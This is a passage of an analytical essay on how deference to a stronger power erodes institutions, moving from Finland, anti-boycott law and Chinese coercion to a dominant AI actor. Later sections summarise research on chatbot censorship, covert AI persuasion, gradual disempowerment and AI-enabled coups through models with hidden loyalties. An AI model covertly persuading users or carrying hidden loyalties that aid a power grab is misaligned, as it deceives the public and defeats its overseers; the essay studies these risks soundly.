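The law is vulnerable if a third company, from a country without such a law, can replace A and B. Refusing together might then earn A and B only 3 each, less than the 6 they would get by giving way. The law would still protect the supplier, but the companies would have good reason to lobby against it.

### The American anti-boycott law

The US Congress passed a law of this kind in 1977. The Arab League was boycotting Israel and blacklisted foreign companies that it thought were too involved there. Arab customers asked American exporters to certify that they did no business with Israel, and an exporter that refused could lose the order to one that agreed.

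US antiboycott law forbids American companies, and the foreign subsidiaries they control, from supporting a foreign boycott of a country friendly to the United States. They may not refuse to deal with the boycotted country or a blacklisted firm at a foreign government's request, or answer questions about their business there. They must also report such requests to the Commerce Department, which gives officials a record of pressure that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. But a company may obey an Arab country's ban on importing Israeli goods, and its staff living in that country may follow local law. The law thus distinguishes a government's rules for its own territory from its demands elsewhere. The airlines that relabelled Taiwan for customers in Canada had no similar rule they could cite to refuse.

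In 1993 the hospital supplier Baxter International pleaded guilty to giving boycott officials information about its business in Israel, and paid about $6.5 million in penalties. In 1984 a federal appeals court had rejected a claim by two manufacturers, Briggs & Stratton and Trane, that the ban on answering boycott questionnaires violated their freedom of speech.

It is hard to say how much the law achieved. Several Arab governments began accepting certificates that listed where goods were made, instead of declarations that the goods were not Israeli. American exports to the region also kept growing, but oil money would have increased them anyway. The boycott itself weakened for political reasons after Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979.

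The law would be difficult to extend to speech because it forbids specific acts in response to a foreign government's demands. If Congress had widened it beyond boycotts, it could have covered the Chinese regulator's letter to the airlines, but not a film scene that a studio cut before anyone asked. Punishing companies for staying silent would amount to forcing them to speak, which American courts would probably not allow.

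### Europe's unused instrument

The European Union has tried to deter the stronger power itself. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), has been in force since December 2023. It defines economic coercion as applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to press the EU or a member state into a particular choice, according to a Council press release reposted by IEU Monitoring (2023). The campaign against H&M would probably not qualify, since it punished a company for its own statement and made no demands of the Swedish government.

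The European Commission first examines a case of suspected coercion. The member governments, meeting in the Council, then decide whether it is coercion, by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The target for that decision is eight weeks, according to the European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries*. If talks with the other country fail, the Commission can restrict that country's trade, investment and access to public contracts.

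By early November 2026 the EU had never used its anti-coercion instrument. It came closest in January, when President Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10 per cent tariff, rising to 25 per cent, until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. Fortune (2026) reported that President Macron wanted to activate the instrument, but the other governments preferred to talk first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). Trump dropped the threat within days. The possibility of retaliation may have helped, but he had also just held talks with the head of NATO.

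*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the think tank Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), blames the voting rule. It counts 27 publicly known episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected seven states, and twelve members were not affected by any. There have therefore never been enough states with a direct interest in a response to secure one by themselves. A vote would not necessarily fail, because other states might support a neighbour, and most governments have never had to decide. But those other states would have little at stake.

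In October 2026 France and Germany proposed a faster instrument, whose countermeasures would take effect unless a qualified majority opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade tool* (2026). If seven states wanted to act and the other twenty abstained, a finding of coercion would fail under the present rule, but the countermeasures would take effect under the proposed one. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, think the EU already has the tools it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will to use them. Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, which proposes that the Commission make the finding of coercion while governments keep control of retaliation. These two positions are in some tension, because a rule that lets hesitant governments stop a case early is one reason the political will is missing.

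### Norway, Australia and Lithuania

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer in prison for inciting subversion. Norway's parliament appoints the committee and the government does not control it, but China still suspended talks on a trade agreement, stopped high-level political contacts and delayed Norwegian salmon at the border. Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90 per cent to below 30 per cent by 2013, although some of its fish reached China through Vietnam. In 2014 Norwegian ministers declined to meet the Dalai Lama. Relations resumed in December 2016 with a joint statement in which Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests, and said it "will do its best to avoid any future damage to the bilateral relations".

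Australia had far more to lose. In April 2020 its government called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins. China then imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley and up to 218 per cent on wine, and obstructed imports of coal, beef, timber and lobster. That November Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances, which included hostile media reports and government money for a research institute critical of China. Prime Minister Scott Morrison rejected these demands about domestic speech.

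In September 2021 the Australian treasurer said exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion over a year, while sales of the same goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Those sales made up about four-fifths of the loss, helped by high coal prices. Winemakers did much worse. Their sales to mainland China fell from more than A$1 billion a year to almost nothing. China never restricted iron ore, which its steel mills needed. The Labor government elected in 2022 softened the tone, promising to "cooperate where we can, disagree where we must". China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024. Australia dropped its complaints at the World Trade Organization over barley and wine, but kept its laws against foreign interference and its ban on Huawei in 5G networks.

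Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in November 2021 under the name "Taiwanese", where most countries insist on "Taipei". Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods, and China pressed multinational companies to remove Lithuanian parts from their products. By China's own count, Lithuanian exports to China fell by 80 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. In January 2022 President Gitanas Nausėda called the choice of name a mistake. The German-Baltic chamber of commerce warned that German-owned factories might close. The EU brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization but suspended it in 2024 and let it lapse. DW traces the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument to this dispute, though the Commission had begun consulting on it several months earlier. Gintautas Paluckas, who became prime minister in late 2024, called the office's name a serious mistake and wanted to restore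 normal relations, but his government did not change it.

| Country | China's share of its goods exports at the time | What it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 2% | A written promise to respect China's core interests |
| Australia | About 40% | A softer tone and two dropped trade complaints |
| Lithuania | About 1% | Public regret by its leaders, but no change of name |

Of the three countries, Australia had the most trade at stake but made the smallest political concession. It could hold out because China depended on its iron ore and because it found other customers. Norway's total loss was small, but its fish exporters and diplomats wanted access that only Beijing could restore. Three cases are too few to establish a rule. In all three countries, newspapers kept criticising China, and Norwegian commentators freely attacked the 2016 statement. Accommodation stayed mostly within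 foreign policy, where Paasikivi had tried to keep it in Finland.

### Finland after Kekkonen

The publication of Paasikivi's diaries tested how far Finland had recovered. He had meant them to be published after his death. Kekkonen saw extracts in the late 1950s and was horrified to find that the man who had designed the policy of friendship was bitterly hostile to the Soviet Union. When the volumes covering 1945 to 1956 were due to appear in 1985, President Koivisto and the Soviet ambassador tried to stop them, with support from several politicians and academics, but failed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* describes publication as an important moment for ordinary Finns, because the diaries expressed patriotism without the official pro-Soviet phrases. They also showed readers that a politician had made concessions to Moscow without believing in them.

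The parties that had been "offside" in the 1970s also entered government: the Rural Party in 1983, the conservative National Coalition in 1987 and the Christian League in 1991. Before the 1987 election, the leaders of the conservatives, the Centre Party and the Swedish People's Party had secretly agreed to govern together. Koivisto ignored the agreement and had the conservative Harri Holkeri form a government with the Social Democrats. He ended the conservatives' exclusion with the same presidential power that Kekkonen had used to maintain it, and Moscow did not retaliate.

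Parliament then reduced that power. In 1991 it limited presidents to two consecutive terms, introduced direct popular elections, and allowed the president to dissolve parliament only at the prime minister's request. The constitution of 2000 let parliament choose the prime minister and required the president to conduct foreign policy with the government. Under these rules no president could repeat Kekkonen's career by ordinary means. But a term limit offers little protection if nearly all politicians agree to suspend it, and in 1973 parliament had set the constitution aside by a majority of more than five-sixths.

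### Habits that outlasted the Soviet Union

Koivisto did not need Soviet favour to stay in office, yet he remained cautious. On 10 January 1991 he told reporters that Finland would not interfere in internal Soviet matters, and that even economic aid to the Baltic states might look like a political statement. Three days later Soviet forces killed 14 people in Vilnius. Sweden's foreign minister sent his Soviet counterpart a letter of regret, while Koivisto still called the matter internal. When Claes Andersson, leader of the Left Alliance, criticised the Soviet action, Koivisto wrote to reprimand him. In Koivisto's defence, Finland was quietly sending aid to Estonia under the heading of cultural cooperation, and the danger was real, as a group of Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev a few months later. But that danger does not explain why he needed to reprimand a Finnish party leader.

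In *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation?*, David Arter treats this as the start of "post-Finlandisation", which he argues lasted until 2022. In 2006 the Green politician Heidi Hautala told a ceremonial sitting of parliament that the Russian parliament had become as powerless as it was under the tsars. The Speaker, Paavo Lipponen, called the remark boorish. The next year the defence minister, Jyri Häkämies, told an audience in Washington that Finland's three main security challenges were "Russia, Russia and Russia". The president and prime minister both said he was speaking only for himself.

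Researchers were careful too. The director of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, which is linked to parliament, has said that its staff worried about losing funding if they presented Russia too negatively. A report on Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014 never appeared because its writers refused to remove the word "invasion". The novelist Sofi Oksanen describes a case from environmental research in UpNorth. In 2011 the scientist Seppo Knuuttila discovered that waste at a Russian fertiliser plant was releasing large amounts of phosphorus into the Baltic, and his agency questioned his competence and said he was damaging relations with Russia.

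But the penalties had become much milder. Häkämies stayed in the cabinet and Hautala later became a minister, whereas a politician seen as anti-Soviet in 1975 could expect to stay out of office. Some of the caution was probably a sincere policy choice, since 70 per cent of Finns opposed joining NATO in 1996, and Sweden, which had no comparable past, also waited until May 2022 to apply. Arter does not separate these explanations. His best evidence is the unpublished report, where the disputed word accurately described what had happened.

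In a 2026 study funded by the Finnish government, Saari, Lassila and colleagues looked for effects of Russian influence on Finnish policy since the early 2000s. They found that a preference for consensus and caution made indirect influence harder to notice, especially in energy and investment. For example, in December 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, parliament approved a nuclear plant that the Russian state company Rosatom was to build and partly own. The Finnish company cancelled the contract in May 2022. Open pressure, such as sending migrants to the border, generally worked less well. The study comes from the same institute whose researchers had been careful, so it is partly an account of the institute's own past.

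### How Finnish journalists later covered Russia

By the 2010s, the pressure on Finnish journalists came directly from Russia rather than through their own foreign ministry. For the master's thesis *The Finnish Freedom of Speech*, van Ommen (2016) interviewed 18 journalists from 12 Helsinki newspapers. They said neither their editors nor the government interfered with what they wrote about Russia, but they handled Russian sources more carefully than others and felt that writing about Russia carried extra risk. Half of them mentioned Jessikka Aro, a reporter whom pro-Russian internet trolls had harassed after she investigated them. Several Finnish journalists had been unable to get Russian visas, and some newspapers let reporters publish anonymously.

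An unsigned article is better than a missing one, because readers still get the information. The interviewees insisted that harassment had not led to self-censorship. Journalists proud of having the freest press in the world would find it hard to say otherwise, but the interviewees' description of the coverage supports their claim. They said that Finnish papers wrote more negatively about Russia than about other countries, and that tabloids in particular used headlines that frightened people. Most still thought Finlandization was relevant, mainly because of the NATO debate, but a minority rejected the word and pointed out that Finland was applying EU sanctions.

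Finns over about 45 were generally warmer towards Putin's Russia than younger people were, according to a 2020 survey by the business-backed think tank EVA, which UpNorth cites. The interviewees had also believed that older Finns were more hostile to Russia because they remembered the wars. The journalists may have been thinking of their grandparents, whereas most people over 45 in 2020 had gone to school or started work during the Kekkonen years. If so, the schoolbooks and newspapers of the 1970s had a longer effect on the postwar generation than the wars did. Finland's recovery was not entirely its own work, as Oksanen credits EU membership and the European human rights treaty with forcing the country to reform its communication laws.

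### Conditions that seem to matter

Clear limits on accommodation are the best-supported way to contain the damage. Finnish officers knew they would not exercise with Soviet troops, and they refused for more than twenty years, whereas each editor had to decide alone what was too dangerous to print. A newspaper or publisher can set a similar limit by promising in advance to publish any foreign request to change its content. This does little to stop editors from cutting material because they guess a foreign government would object, since then there is no request to publish.

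Having several channels to the stronger power is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. Finland had dozens in the 1970s because every ambitious politician wanted a contact at the Soviet embassy, and this made more people dependent on Moscow. In 1979 the ambassador and the KGB's senior officer disagreed about the conservatives, but Finns outside Kekkonen's circle could not easily compare their views. Several channels weaken a broker if the people using them report to each other or to a ministry that keeps records.

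Rotation in office limits how much influence one broker can accumulate, but it does not remove caution by itself. Koivisto, Kekkonen's successor, remained cautious because he came from the same political generation and had learned the same lessons. The argument for term limits rests mainly on comparing Kekkonen's presidency with what might have happened if his time in office had been limited.

Varied media ownership protected Finnish readers when a small publisher in Tampere printed what a large one in Helsinki would not. It protected Hong Kong much less, because police could freeze Apple Daily's assets. Counting titles can also be misleading if the owners all do business with the same power, because the protection depends on how many of them could afford to lose that business.

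Joint refusal has worked quickly when those refusing had little to lose, as when scholars' protests led Cambridge University Press to restore the articles it had blocked. For companies and small states, it usually requires compensation or compulsion. The Commission plans to present a scheme in December 2026 to support member states under economic pressure, according to GTPO. In the example of the two firms, paying slightly more than 4 to a company that refused alone, or slightly more than 3 to each if both refused, would have the same effect as a fine. Taxpayers would have to pay this compensation every time, whereas an effective fine costs them little more than enforcement. But a fine would not have helped Lithuania, because its problem was that it had refused alone.

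## Would accommodating a dominant AI actor erode institutions from within?

It could, mainly where people depended on the actor for something they could not get elsewhere. No actor is that dominant yet, because several American and Chinese companies sell capable AI models and governments can still punish all of them. The evidence so far therefore concerns actors that are strong but not dominant. It is strongest on chatbots that avoid subjects sensitive to Beijing, and on the US government's treatment of one AI company.

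The answer depends largely on whether the dominant actor is a state, a company or an AI system. A state with a large lead in AI would also have police, borders and diplomats, whereas a company would have contracts and money. An AI system that held power itself would have no close historical precedent.

### A state with a large lead

Control over access to AI could give a leading state the kind of influence that oil gave Moscow, because it could decide which countries get the best models, the chips to run them and help against cyberattacks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and has at times required licences for sales to other countries, so some governments already have to ask Washington for computing power.

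The other mechanisms would also apply to a dominant AI actor. Officials can delay a licence without giving a reason, which leaves the applicant guessing what caused offence. A minister or company founder who can obtain licences becomes a broker. If a whole country might lose its chips over one newspaper's reporting, other firms there have a reason to quiet that newspaper.

A state can also build its limits into the product. China requires companies that offer chatbots to its public to uphold what it calls core socialist values, and people elsewhere use some of the same models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones for comparison. In February and March 2025, the model was asked in Mandarin to comment on each sensitive topic as a social issue in China. Sometimes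 the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". In the other cases, the model's written reasoning often included sensitive points that its final answer left out or reworded. Historians of the Finnish press can seldom compare an editor's draft with the printed article in this way. But the gap is evidence of how DeepSeek trained or filtered the model, not of fear, because a model's reasoning is not a private opinion.

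Users are less likely to notice a softened answer than a refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models in Chinese and English. In English, a model that did not comply usually refused openly. In Chinese, 23 per cent of answers to political questions were deflections, compared with 2 per cent in English. These answers sent the user to official channels, for instance, or were so heavily qualified that they gave little help. An audit that counted only refusals would miss them.

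The same study found that three of the models could tell political criticism from attempts to organise people, labelling ordinary criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Chinese censors have generally tolerated criticism better than calls to gather, yet the models sometimes refused requests that involved no organising. That resembles the editor who drops harmless stories, although the developers may not have intended it.

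The language of the question explains part of the pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared models from several countries and found that those from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. But Claude and GPT, American models that Beijing does not regulate, also refused more often when the questions were in Chinese. Some refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the politician.

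If a foreign newspaper used a Chinese model to summarise the news, it could pass on these omissions even if nobody at the paper was trying to please Beijing. Such omissions are also easier to remedy than they were for a Finnish reader in 1974, because anyone can ask another model the same question.

### A company that others depend on

A company can cancel a critic's account, end a grant or decline to renew a licence, but it cannot arrest critics or stop them at the border. So far there is more evidence that AI companies could influence researchers and journalists this way than that they have done so.

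In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer science professors at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that any professor changed a conclusion, since companies may prefer to fund people who already agree with them. Evidence that companies influence their own researchers is clearer. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters reported that month that Google had told the researchers behind one paper to "strike a positive tone".

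News publishers have a more direct financial interest. The Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media all agreed in 2023 and 2024 to license material to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal with News Corp, its owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The deals did not silence these publishers. The Atlantic, for example, published an article calling its own agreement a devil's bargain. A fair test would apply Chen and Han's method to coverage of AI, with outlets that have no deal as the comparison group. But publishers choose whether to sign, and those that did not may have their own disputes with OpenAI. The New York Times, for example, has been suing the company since December 2023.

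The strictest known limits on speech were in employment contracts. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. In July Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

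Former employees who signed OpenAI's agreement knew what they could not say, but they were also barred from mentioning the restriction, so nobody else knew why they were quiet. One person's refusal and one news report were enough to end the arrangement. Ending it would have been much harder if OpenAI had had no competitors to hire its former staff and no newspapers beyond its influence.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

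In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on how the government could use its AI model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

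On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave them three days to accept, and said that if they refused he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company.

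Hegseth's announcement punished a group for one member's conduct, since it covered even contractors' work that had nothing to do with the military. The court called it a secondary boycott, which the Arab League's blacklist also was. American law prohibits taking part in such boycotts only when foreign governments impose them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen if they stayed. One partner moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Trade associations said their members had "no clear guidance" on products that Claude had helped to make, so contractors had to guess what was allowed, as Finnish editors had.

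Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies did speak up, telling the court that the measures would chill professional debate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of the parallel case in Washington, lists briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. But the employees wrote in a personal capacity, and the technology firms acted mostly through their associations. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place. Hegseth remarked that other suppliers had raised no concerns, but they may have had some and kept quiet.

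Two courts then judged much the same events differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that the company could not reach or alter Claude once the department had installed it. The department had also acted as though it still wanted Claude. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, an under secretary emailed Amodei about a contract: "I think we are very close here." Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers had argued at a July hearing that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". By then, according to the order, their case rested on whether the department could trust the supplier.

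On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It considered weighing the dangers of new technology to be the secretary's job. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it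 has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

The government had a serious argument about control, apart from its treatment of Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military decisions, and many people would agree that elected officials should make those decisions. Judge Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but she found it unlawful to go well beyond that and punish the company for what it had said in public.

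Anthropic is the weaker side in this dispute, so the case is better evidence about states than about dominant companies. It could hold out partly because it could appeal to the courts and partly because the government still wanted its technology. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newest model. China similarly spared Australia's iron ore from its trade restrictions because it needed the ore.

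### When punishment becomes certain

The Soviet embassy in Helsinki used a small staff to read newspapers. AI could let a dominant power read nearly everything people publish and much of what they write in private. The effect on speech would depend on how often the power punished forbidden stories and whether editors knew which stories were forbidden.

In the example of the editor with 100 stories, ten of them forbidden at a penalty of 50 each, the outside power noticed every forbidden story he printed. If it notices only one in ten, the expected loss on a story he knows to be forbidden falls to 5, and he prints the five forbidden stories worth more than 5. If he also cannot tell which stories are forbidden, the expected loss on any story is only 0.5, and he prints nearly everything.

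| Stories printed | Editor does not know which are forbidden | Editor knows |
|---|---|---|
| Power notices one forbidden story in ten | About 86 harmless, 9 forbidden | 90 harmless, 5 forbidden |
| Power notices every forbidden story | About 45 harmless, 5 forbidden | 90 harmless, 0 forbidden |

Better monitoring alone cuts the number of harmless stories printed from 86 to 45. But consistent punishment would probably also teach editors which stories were forbidden, and an editor could run a draft through a similar AI model before printing it. He would then print every harmless story and no forbidden one, as in the bottom right of the table. Consistent punishment would also remove the gaps in enforcement that benefited Finnish readers, as when a small publisher in Tampere got away with printing Solzhenitsyn.

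An AI monitor would also make mistakes, which matter because most stories are harmless. If it wrongly punished 5 per cent of harmless stories, each would carry an expected loss of 2.5, and the editor would drop about 22 of the 90. A power that wanted general caution might not mind such errors, or might keep its rules vague on purpose.

Some evidence suggests that people react less to surveillance than this arithmetic implies, since Karpa's reminder about monitoring had only a small effect in Kazakhstan. The people surveyed may already have assumed that somebody was watching. However, the simulation by Daymude and colleagues assumes that surveillance is no burden to the authority, and AI makes that assumption more realistic.

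### When the weaker side cannot resist

A large enough lead in AI could remove the protection that Finland got from its capacity to fight. Suppose control of a small country is worth 10 to a stronger state, but overcoming resistance would bring losses of 8, leaving a net value of 2. If the small country's deference is worth 4, the stronger state will prefer deference. The small country can even refuse some demands, as long as what it still concedes is worth more than 2.

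If autonomous weapons and better surveillance cut the cost of overcoming resistance to 3, taking control would net the dominant power 7, and deference worth 4 would no longer protect the small country's independence. The country would have to concede almost twice as much and could refuse little. Its capacity to resist therefore protects free speech at home as well as independence.

The example leaves out other reasons for restraint, such as how third countries would react, and some states do not want to control their neighbours. A lead might also be temporary, or too small to matter against a country with nuclear weapons. But the reasoning applies to any leverage the weaker side has, including a company's technology or a population's labour.

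### An AI system that holds power itself

If an AI system had power of its own, people would depend on it for whatever it ran, perhaps including payments, hospitals and the police. The limits it set might be hard to work out, because even its developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. But they would be easier to test than the limits Moscow set for Finland, because thousands of people could put questions to the system in a day, while a Finnish politician had to wait for a meeting with the Soviet ambassador.

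Brokers might matter less for the same reason. Kekkonen's influence rested on conversations that his rivals could not have. If everyone could talk to the system directly, nobody could easily claim to be the only person who understood it. That would change if only a few officials or engineers could use the most capable version. Whether the system would punish a group for one member's speech depends on its goals, which the historical cases don't help predict.

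Taking an AI system's advice because it is usually right is not accommodation, since it involves neither fear nor hope of favour, but it could still weaken public argument. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against each participant's opening position on a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more, because they assumed that an AI could not be persuaded.

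The experiments dealt with exercise times, which have little to do with politics, and nobody in them had anything to fear. If the finding held for serious subjects, though, people might stop objecting to a powerful system simply because objecting seemed pointless. Finns at least believed that Soviet officials could change their minds, and the officials sometimes did.

### Persuasion instead of pressure

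An actor that could change people's opinions directly would have less need to frighten editors. AI models are good at this in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than the human experts did in nearly 20,000 conversations, but finds no evidence of comparable effects outside experiments.

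A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), supports that doubt. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

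The covert chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up, so some participants may have seen few of its arguments. The experiment also covered only one policy over two months. A dominant actor could push everyone the same way on many subjects for years, and nobody knows whether such small shifts would add up or fade. A one-point shift can also decide a close vote. Still, the result suggests that covert persuasion is a weak tool, and that an actor trying to suppress discussion of a subject would achieve more by pressuring a few dozen editors and publishers, whose choices affect all their readers.

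Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think survey experiments overstate the danger of chatbot persuasion because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That argument depends on people having a choice. An AI system that ran a benefits office or a school could start such conversations with people who needed its services and could not get them elsewhere.

### Two arguments about losing control

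Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions could stop serving people even if nobody set out to take power. They think governments and markets respond to people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers who then spend their wages. Pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. If AI replaced most of this work, that need would disappear, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

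Competition would drive the change, because a firm or state that kept people in charge would lose to one that did not, much like the clothing company that refused alone in the earlier example. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Every citizen would then be like a publisher who needs market access and has no other market to go to.

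The best historical evidence for this argument is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and often listens less to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Norway has large oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, but it does not refute the argument, because it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its people heavily. It does suggest that institutions that were already strong can survive some loss of the state's dependence on its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If it stalled, people might have years to change course.

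In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine deliberate seizures of power. A coup today needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. A head of government or company might deploy systems loyal to him personally, or a developer might build hidden loyalties into models that others then install. A small group might also keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself. Davidson et al. recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup no matter who gives the order, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties.

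The Anthropic case shows why such rules are hard to agree on. A supplier's ban on mass domestic surveillance is roughly the kind of check they recommend. But a government can reply that the supplier might have hidden loyalties, which is close to what the Pentagon argued. Outside inspection would address both worries better than trusting either the government or the supplier.

The two arguments also have different implications for accommodation. After a successful coup, the new rulers could simply give orders, as Beijing did in Hong Kong. Gradual disempowerment leaves elections and newspapers in place and would look much more like Finland. But Finnish governments that gave way to Moscow still needed Finnish voters, workers and conscripts, who could eventually push back. A government that needed its citizens less would have less reason to stop conceding.

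### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Competition between suppliers is the best protection at present. A newspaper that dislikes one AI company's terms can use another's model, and a publisher can license its archive to several companies, whereas Finland could not choose another neighbour. But competition protects customers better than it protects a company that refuses a government. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because, as he said, he "had many other vendors to choose from". Competition also helps little if one state sets the terms for every supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth had told his department to put the "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

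An AI actor might also not care what anyone says about it. The Soviet Union watched Finnish editorials because it worried about West Germany and NATO, and a power that felt completely secure might ignore them. But strong states do not always ignore criticism. In its memorandum on Anthropic, the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", although it had far more power than the company. Even if an AI actor said truthfully that it did not mind criticism, people who depended on it might not believe this, and people can censor themselves over a danger they only imagine. Finnish officials were still cautious about Russia years after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

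Finally, Finland, Hong Kong and the firms that sell in China are weak grounds for prediction. There are few such cases, and they are well known because deference spread into domestic speech or politics, so they are little evidence of how often that happens. When China punished Norway and Australia, newspapers in both countries kept criticising it. The historical cases are more useful for recognising early signs, such as a politician whose career depends on an AI supplier's trust, or newspaper reporters who have stopped proposing stories on a particular subject.
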